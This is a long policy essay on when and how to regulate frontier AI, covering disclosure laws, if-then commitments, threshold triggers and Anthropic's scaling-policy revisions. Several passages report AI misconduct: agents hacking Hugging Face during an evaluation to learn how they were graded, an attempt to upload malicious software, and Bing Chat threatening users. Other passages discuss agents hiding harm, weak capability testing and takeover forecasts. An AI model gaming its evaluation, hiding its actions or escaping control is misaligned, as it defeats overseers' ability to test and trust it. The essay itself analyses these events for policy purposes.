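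Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest academic treatment of this problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the available evidence on AI is skewed, so regulators who require a high standard of proof will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. Others have no precedent, and a good safety record can then mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

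Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Sceptics of climate action used similar language in 1990. Casper and colleagues compare these statements with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047. They also criticise an article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

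The history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are famous because the dangers turned out to be real, and a list of such cases leaves out the feared harms that never came. Amodei also doesn't fit the pattern well, because he was asking for some regulation of his own industry and warning loudly about its dangers.

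On the main question, Casper and colleagues are closer to Amodei than their paper's title suggests. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They write that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, argument for postponing substantive rules. But it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing understanding. Without a duty to document risks, for example, companies have a reason to avoid writing them down. The paper cites common legal advice that internal records of a danger can be shown to a jury.

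Casper and colleagues' category of process regulation is much wider than the state laws, so their argument supports more than disclosure as a first step. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models with the government and requiring an independent third party to assess each system's risks, which none of the three state laws requires. Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in June 2026, sixteen months after Casper and colleagues proposed independent assessments that governments could require immediately. They would probably accept his postponing a power to block releases, but their argument gives him no reason to postpone outside testing.

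### When today's models are a poor guide to later ones

Requiring disclosure first works best if each generation of models resembles the last, because regulators can then study the current one, identify trends and write rules for the next. Greenblatt thought Amodei relied too heavily on this assumption. If AI systems take over AI research, he argued, a single year might bring as much software progress as many years do now. The resulting systems might use quite different methods, so people might learn little about them by studying current models. He also expected that people might be unable to understand what such systems were doing, even after long investigation.

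In January this was mostly conjecture, but by November 2026 there was some evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full RSI might be less than a year away.

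Acceleration also makes the lead-time problem worse. If the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would grow 100-fold during a law's one-year lead time, instead of tenfold. There are reasons to doubt that this will happen. METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, and designing good tests is a large part of safety research. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also suggest much slower growth on real work. Even a twofold speed-up would be far less than many years of progress in one year.

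Amodei's best answer is that theory has a poor record too. He wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. If today's models are a poor guide to later ones, as the critics argue, they are also a poor guide to the safeguards that later ones will need, and a legislature that acts now may require the wrong safeguards.

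Some critics, including the campaign group ControlAI, conclude that governments should control whether companies build such systems at all. In response to the June essay, a member of the group argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI globally, not only its deployment. Suppose Calder trains a model, never releases it, and sets it to work designing a successor. A government that can only block releases couldn't stop this work. If Calder loses control of the model during the work, the harm comes before anyone applies for permission to release it. Mowshowitz found the same gap in Amodei's June proposals.

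ControlAI's staff member also thought that Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI would force everyone to cut corners on safety to win. In January, Amodei had already called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because AI is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce a halt. Greenblatt, by contrast, thought the United States and China could verify a deal to slow down, perhaps one in which each side destroyed a large part of its computing hardware, though he did not expect governments to have the will for it. In 2023, Anthropic itself had named halting AI progress as a possible response if safety proved nearly impossible.

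A global limit on development would probably take longer to put in place than any other measure in this dispute, because rival governments would have to negotiate it and build ways to verify each other's compliance. Its supporters therefore have the strongest reason to start early, but their case is also the hardest to make because the measure is the most burdensome and the evidence for it is the least direct.

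### Weak laws that stand in the way of strong ones

People with no view on when powerful AI will arrive may still worry that a transparency law will displace stricter ones. Legislators could feel they have dealt with the problem and move on, or a federal disclosure law could preempt state laws that go further.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make both arguments in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Their example is facial recognition. By 2019, support was growing for a ban on its use by the police, and several companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation with affected groups but let the police keep using the technology.

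In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times op-ed, mainly because he thought AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" (quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, 2025). He thought these systems could fundamentally change the world within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill. Amodei repeated his argument to Patel in February 2026, calling ten years "an eternity" given the dangers he expected.

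Brennan and colleagues were worried by Amodei's alternative, which was for the White House and Congress to write a national transparency standard that could then supersede the state laws. They agreed that disclosure was necessary and urgent, but thought a federal law that required basic disclosures and stopped states from adding anything stricter could be as harmful as no law. Their priorities were broader than catastrophic risk. They wanted bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before deployment, limits on the use of personal data and stronger antitrust enforcement. A federal standard might block the states from enacting some of these too.

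Amodei's argument about pace also applies to his own proposal, though with less force. A transparency standard would be better than a decade without one because it would at least produce information, and Congress could strengthen it at any time. But if the standard preempted state law, only Congress could strengthen it. States can sometimes pass a law and bring it into force within months, while Congress, by Amodei's account, can take several years. A preemptive standard would therefore lengthen the lead time for every later rule on the same subject, which is a problem if the next step has to be very fast.

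The states' experience gives mixed support to the political half of the argument. New York used California's weaker law as the template for cutting back the original RAISE Act, though Hochul had her own objections to that bill and might have weakened it anyway. In Illinois, the earlier laws don't seem to have stopped legislators from adding an audit requirement to California's wording.

The difference between New York and Illinois suggests that a disclosure law can be either a ceiling or a floor for regulation, depending on who uses it. Illinois legislators could treat it as a floor because no federal law stopped them. Under the standard that Brennan and colleagues feared, a state would have to persuade Congress before it could add audits.

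## The case that binding rules are still premature

Amodei and the critics who find him too slow both want binding safety rules eventually. Others oppose such rules even given the evidence available in 2026. Some think nobody yet knows how to write good ones, and others think the rules would do more damage than the dangers they address.

### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences and is known for its long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, describes the exchange, which followed a long post by Amodei defending Anthropic's approach. Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for testing while China, which would not adopt the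 same constraints, moved ahead. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet and that would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks's point about the queue is serious only if the testers are slow. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, and Calder's finished model waits three months for approval, a rival that kept pace with Calder and faced no queue could by then release a model with a time horizon about 1.8 times as long. After a two-week wait, the rival's time horizon would be only about 10% longer.

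At the moment they would probably be slow, because few of them exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed shortly before Anthropic's and found that "most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built". The missing parts included measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. This is a good argument against a testing requirement that takes effect immediately, but a weak one against a requirement with a preparation period, since companies and agencies have little reason to build a testing system that no law requires.

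Amodei replied to the argument about capture that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The June framework does this, so a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget would be entirely exempt. The exemption doesn't help a company that has just passed the threshold, which would have to pay for much the same tests as Anthropic from a far smaller income. Amodei added that the cost of computing power concentrates the industry anyway. He is probably right, but this makes it hard to check whether such rules help smaller competitors, because the number of frontier developers might fall with or without a testing law.

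His answer was less detailed on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall these models or stop users from removing their safeguards, so a cautious regulator would have more reason to block them than models that stay on a company's servers. Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, but Kahn doesn't report how the rules would do this.

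Kahn himself sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Neither comparison fully answers the objection. A city can lose a few restaurants without much harm to competition, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The comparison with China is also limited because a labelling rule doesn't delay a model's release.

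Sacks predicts that the burdens of an agency will start at once, and he bases almost nothing in this objection on when AI will do serious harm. His prediction would look wrong if an agency cleared models within weeks and new companies kept reaching the frontier. He does not oppose all legislation. In March he said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

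Supporters of an agency can best answer him by pointing to June, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic faced no queue, but it also had no published test it could have passed beforehand. The British government later began assessing what losing access to American models would cost its economy. If governments will intervene anyway once a model frightens them, the realistic alternative to a slow agency may be an order like this one, issued without warning.

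### Voluntary standards and existing law

Free-market writers would rely mostly on existing laws. According to *Radical Optionality*, a report on regulating advanced AI, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants government to enforce current law and help industry set voluntary standards. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, credited professional bodies and non-governmental groups with developing important norms for the use of algorithms. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered.

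Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, explains why a free-market lawyer might reject even privately run testing. He criticises a scheme in which governments would set safety goals and license private organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. The companies being assessed would pay the verifiers, as happens with credit-rating agencies, so the verifiers might hesitate to fail a good customer. They would also assess whole systems, whereas Stout thinks the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them.

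Suppose Calder's model is good at finding security flaws, and its customers include a hospital and an extortionist. A licensed verifier would examine the model. Stout would prefer that Calder monitor for anomalous use, and perhaps check the identity of people seeking the model's most sensitive features, while the law punishes the extortion. He also wants the hospital to get the model quickly. He expects security to come from the wide spread of defensive AI, and he fears licensed verifiers would slow it.

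This approach assumes that serious harm will come from identifiable people misusing AI, and at a scale that courts and better defences can handle. A fairly direct counterexample came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's own agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. No customer was involved, so checking customers' identities would not have helped.

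Existing law also has trouble with very large harms. A court can order compensation only after the damage, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms. And companies can drop voluntary safeguards to save money, as Amodei warned about classifiers.

Some opponents object to binding rules more because they distrust governments than because they trust markets. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that governments would manage AI risk poorly because they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. It added that no government was politically ready to regulate misalignment, in which AI systems act on their own against human interests. This second claim has held up poorly, since all three state disclosure laws now cover models that escape their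 developers' control.

### Slow adoption and fast attackers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed theory of why there is time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that people can stay in control of it without "drastic policy interventions". Businesses have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before it changes the economy. In slides for a talk based on the paper, Narayanan says the transformative effects will come "over decades".

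The argument that AI will be adopted slowly doesn't imply that all harm will be slow, though people often read it that way. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for the legal department. It says that slow adoption explains the effects on jobs, while the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. This view of misuse therefore doesn't predict when harm will arrive, only that society can keep it tolerable by strengthening its defences.

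They call this resilience. Resilience against cyberattacks means using AI to find and fix weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. Resilience against biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, both of which help whether or not the attacker used AI. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely.

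They compare this with trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked, at enormous cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To contain dangerous capabilities, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and then later technologies. They also point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

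They do not reject every restriction, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure acts before harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's proposed power to block releases would act before harm and burden people who did not cause it, though it would not bypass the normal process if Congress enacted it after debate.

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering Derek Thompson (2026), who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, he concludes that it isn't and that government may have to stop companies from selling some products. He thinks AI is different because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. If he is right, defenders may not know what to prepare for.

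Resilience also takes time to build, probably longer than a testing law takes to put in place, because a regulator has to deal with a few frontier developers while a resilience programme has to reach thousands of hospitals, schools and small agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this kind of coordinated work and has done little of it. They also accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The best case for combining the two policies is that a delay of a few months, though of little use by itself, could help a hospital a lot if it spends those months patching its systems.

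### What changed after the summer

By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had revised part of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now thought the evidence about cyberattacks was enough to warrant urgent action. They wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and called for standards on how the companies are run. These proposals go well beyond relying on existing law, though Kapoor and Narayanan still preferred to address specific risks, and put more faith in controlling AI agents than in getting the agents' goals right.

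They thought the incidents supported another of their claims, the continuity hypothesis. As they apply it here, people should see AI agents misbehave in minor ways well before the agents can do grave damage. OpenAI's agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

This is evidence for their view, but it is weaker than it looks because the known cases would not include a more capable agent that hid its traces. Somebody also has to report a small harm before it can serve as a warning, and these warnings took time to reach the public. Details of many other incidents came out only around September, including an attempt by OpenAI's agents to upload malicious software to a repository.

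A catastrophe with no smaller incidents before it would count heavily against the continuity hypothesis, as would the discovery that an agent had been concealing serious harm for months. Narayanan (2026) also said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published what they describe in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests otherwise, though faster progress on benchmarks is not the same as AI running the research.

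Amodei's September forecast can be tested sooner. He warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. If nothing close to a takeover has happened by the end of September 2027, the case for patience will look somewhat stronger. That won't settle the question, because Amodei said only that a takeover could happen, and better defences might have prevented it.

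### The Tennessee chatbot bill

Dwarkesh Patel raised a different worry in his February interview with Amodei. He expected the benefits of AI to reach people slowly, which would give legislators plenty of time to block them, and he thought legislators may block the wrong things. A chatbot that acts as a friend is easy to understand and unsettles people, so it attracts more attention than the design of a pathogen classifier. Patel therefore feared that a patchwork of state laws would deprive people of better health care and companionship without addressing the dangers Amodei described. He made no forecast of his own about when those dangers would arrive, and accepted Amodei's view that they were near.

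His example was Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, filed in December 2025. As introduced, the bill made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, according to Legilist's *SB 1493*. The same penalty applied to training AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. An injured user could claim $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss, and a court could order the developer to shut the system down until it complied with the law. The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warned that the bill would criminalise core features of virtually every major chatbot.

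Amodei called the chatbot bill "dumb" but was not very worried. He said that most such bills fail and that officials often don't enforce the unworkable ones that pass. He also thought that regulators in rich countries struggle to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He was more concerned that drug approval would not keep up with discoveries made using AI. He admitted that weak enforcement is also a problem for good laws, such as sensible safety laws.

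Amodei was right about this bill. It originally included prison penalties for developers. On 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text with a plan for an advisory council, and the House then replaced that with an order for a state commission to study AI. The governor signed the study into law on 22 May, with a report due by 31 January 2027, according to the legislative record on FastDemocracy.

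Another Tennessee bill gives some support to Patel's other worry, that the serious dangers get missed. It would have created safety requirements for large AI companies, but an analyst told a state advisory council that its scope had shrunk significantly after a White House review (StateScoop, 2026). The bill passed the House, and the last action LegiScan's *TN HB1898* lists is its arrival in the Senate on 20 April.

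Patel's argument would be much weaker if states regularly repaired or dropped their clumsy bills, as Tennessee did in about four months, while passing careful ones about catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed some careful laws of this kind, which require disclosure and don't cover companion chatbots. Supporters of binding rules can also say that his complaint is about which laws legislatures write, not how soon. Postponing a testing law for frontier models would not have stopped anyone in Tennessee from filing a bill against chatbots.

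## The case for passing rules now that take effect when a danger threshold is reached

Legislators who are unsure whether a danger is real could still pass a rule against it that binds companies only once a test shows that models have become dangerous. People who expect this within a year would expect a strict rule by then, while those who think it will never happen would be accepting little more than the cost of the tests.

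Passing a rule in advance would shorten the lead time. If legislators start work only after they accept the evidence, passage and preparation add to the time spent waiting for it. If they pass the rule beforehand, passage and most of the preparation happen during that wait. Once the evidence arrives, the remaining delay is the time someone needs to decide that a model meets the rule's condition, plus any preparation companies could not do earlier. Passage can take a year or more, but an official with a test result might make that decision in weeks.

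### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the first company policies of this kind. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) introduces the idea and gives its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must either have safeguards Y in place or delay the model.

His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment would apply if the model's advice gave this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store its weights securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely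 to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not keep the model.

In 2024, Karnofsky wanted companies to try such commitments before legislators required them, and thought regulation might follow "as soon as two or so years from now", or around September 2026. So his plan also involved waiting, though more to gain practice with the tests and safeguards than to get proof of danger. He warned that if AI progressed fast enough, the commitments might not be ready in time. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

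### Ways to make a rule faster

The quickest design puts the trigger in the statute itself, so legislators have to choose something measurable. The computing used in training is easy to count but is a poor guide to what a model can do. A test of the model's abilities is a better guide, but models may outgrow the test within a year, and only the legislature could replace it.

Legislators could instead name the danger and let an agency choose and update the test. New York's new office has a little of this power over disclosure, but it can't require safeguards. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Delegation alone therefore saves less time than a trigger, and is most useful for keeping a trigger up to date.

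Licensing private evaluators shortens the preparation, because they can hire staff and practise before the rules take effect. Anthropic has said broader outside review of its risk reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. A law requiring companies to use them would help much more.

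Emergency powers can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. Under American drug law, for example, the government can put a new drug under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice if this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order lapses after two years, or three at most, unless officials complete the ordinary process. An AI agency could have a similar power to restrict a model for, say, 90 days while it gathers evidence. The government already acts in emergencies without such limits, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

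Review and sunset clauses limit the harm from a mistaken rule, which may persuade some legislators to vote before the evidence is conclusive, though they don't bring the rule into force any sooner. A sunset clause can also end a rule that was working. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. If a danger is likely to grow, it is probably safer to require a review and keep the rule in force unless legislators repeal it.

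### A bioweapon filter rule from start to finish

Suppose Congress passes a law in January 2027 requiring the classifiers that Amodei suggested to Patel, with a trigger added. An agency has a year to license evaluators and publish a test. Developers must have a working filter ready by the same deadline, though they need not switch it on.

The trigger is a rise of 10 percentage points in a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks. The tasks resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon but use a harmless organism, an approach that Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay describes. The filter must be turned on unless the evaluator can rule out a rise that large. In March 2028, Calder AI, the fictional developer, finishes a new model.

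| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Calder gives the model to an evaluator chosen by the agency. Calder pays the agency, and the agency pays the evaluator. |
| 14 | The evaluator finishes a quick screening test. Shown photographs of failed experiments, the model diagnoses the faults about as well as an expert does, so the evaluator can't rule out the 10-point rise. |
| 17 | The evaluator reports to the agency, which has ten days to check that the evaluator followed the published method. |
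| 27 | The agency confirms the finding. If it had done nothing, the finding would have stood. |
| 34 | The duty binds. Calder may release the model, but only with the filter on. |
| 64 | Calder's time to appeal to a panel of scientists runs out. It can challenge the panel's decision in a federal court, but the filter stays on meanwhile. |

The duty takes effect 20 days after the finding. At METR's estimated doubling rate, time horizons would grow by about 13% in that time, compared with 32-fold over a lead time as long as the RAISE Act's. This comparison somewhat overstates the trigger's advantage, because it leaves out the slow work that Congress, the agency and the developers did earlier.

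Calder appeals and pays for a proper trial with 60 volunteers. Half of them use the model, and the other half have only search engines and textbooks. Nine of the 30 with the model complete the tasks, against three of the 30 without it, so the best estimate of the uplift is 20 points, twice the trigger. But the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30) = 0.1,

or 10 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 40 points. The trial can neither confirm a 10-point rise nor rule one out. To get a margin of 5 points either way, Calder would need about 920 volunteers.

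The result therefore depends on who has to prove what. The filter stays on under this law, but if the law had required proof of a 10-point rise, Calder could have switched it off on the same evidence. So a trigger doesn't let legislators escape the evidence dilemma, because they still have to decide in advance how much doubt should be enough, without knowing what form that doubt will take.

Lawmakers can reasonably accept a lot of doubt when they require a filter, because running one is a fairly small burden. Blocking a release is a much larger one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), in October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that set a very high bar for blocking a release. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than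 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A higher bar for blocking a model than for filters makes sense, but evaluators could probably rarely show that a risk was imminent, judging by how little Anthropic could establish about its own model.

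### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could confirm

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it reached certain thresholds, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below them.

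Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections that month without having determined whether the model needed them, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not rule out the model helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, and so wanted to "bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

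Classifiers now monitored users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, which would slow the theft of such large files and give the company more time to notice. Much of this was ready because Anthropic had begun preparing before the previous model, which turned out not to need these protections.

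Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's later rewriting, but he also says he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. His account is fairly good evidence that a trigger can work when the burden of proof favours caution and the safeguard is within the company's means.

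The policy was much less successful at persuading people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to other companies and governments. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, it still could not say whether the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon. When it announced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had supported a long laboratory trial, but that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

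### What version 3 gave up

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the publication of the interview in which Amodei told Patel that the evidence might become stronger within the year. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that effective government engagement was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Both statements could be true, since a sudden scare can prompt a government to act when gradual progress doesn't. But Anthropic's own experience with thresholds gave little reason to expect the evidence to become clear that soon.

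The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 dropped this. It kept the ASL-3 protections and moved the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. It also added risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

Karnofsky's main defence is that the old thresholds had started to distort Anthropic's judgment. The next levels would probably have required the company to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and he thought it could not do so in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold could have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant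 abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told them in almost every conversation to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, said the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a later revision.

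Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revisions and included some kind of escape clause in case reckless competitors pulled ahead. Karnofsky accepts that the company nonetheless gave people the impression of a firm promise. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and added that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition was the real problem.

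That last point seems right, and it makes version 3 a better argument for statutory triggers than against them. A law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, so Anthropic would not fall behind them by obeying it. It could also give the decision to someone with less to lose from declaring a threshold crossed. But it would not make the thresholds easier to measure.

### Reasons to test weakly

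A developer that must run an expensive safeguard if its model does well on a test has a reason not to try very hard to get a high score. It can prompt the model badly, or give it one attempt where a real user would make twenty. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own safety policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought this had made little difference. These gaps arose without a law being involved, and they could have arisen without anyone being dishonest.

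In the Calder example, the agency chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator doesn't need to please developers to get work. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That stops a developer from paying for a particular answer, but if developers can also choose their evaluators, they can avoid the strict ones next time. A law could also make evaluators prove that their test works by running it on an older model known to have some of the relevant abilities.

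Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, defined as fully doing the job of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have concluded that the old threshold was badly defined, or it may have wanted to avoid crossing it. Outsiders can't easily tell which. Changing a threshold in a statute would at least have required a public vote by legislators.

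The higher threshold is also hard to measure. In the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was just below that, and the uncertainty about the overall speed-up extended well above and below it. If a legal duty began at a doubling, companies and regulators would argue about the uncertainty in the estimates while the acceleration continued.

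### Triggers for the wrong danger

Threshold rules only cover dangers that someone has written a threshold for. Anthropic's old policy listed hacking as an ability under assessment but set no formal threshold for it, and Williams and Freund point out that version 3 removed the references to hacking altogether. By June, hacking was the danger that Amodei could demonstrate. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's thresholds into law that spring, the law would have had a trigger for biological weapons but none for hacking, the most urgent problem of the summer.

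Triggers can also be too broad. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions people might have set in 2020, including AI that shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition, so companies should pause. But a model far too weak to do much harm can show what looks like deception in a test, and a law with that trigger might have halted the industry over such a model. Supporters of a pause may instead see the list as proof that people keep excusing each new warning sign.

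Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring preparations that help against several dangers. Strong protection for model weights is useful whether a thief wants to use the model to make a virus or to launch a cyberattack. For a danger that nobody foresaw, a temporary emergency power would probably work better than a longer list of triggers.

### How much legislators would have to delegate

Anthropic's July policy says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Legislators who followed this advice would delegate most of the important decisions to those third parties.

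Many of them would be reluctant. Governor Hochul had found the original RAISE Act too vague, and Sacks objected to this kind of discretion in his attack on an AI agency. The Supreme Court has also made broad federal delegation riskier. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency that claims a power of great economic importance has needed clear authorisation from Congress. In *Loper Bright* in 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress could still let an agency choose the test, but it would have to say plainly that the agency may require safeguards or block a release.

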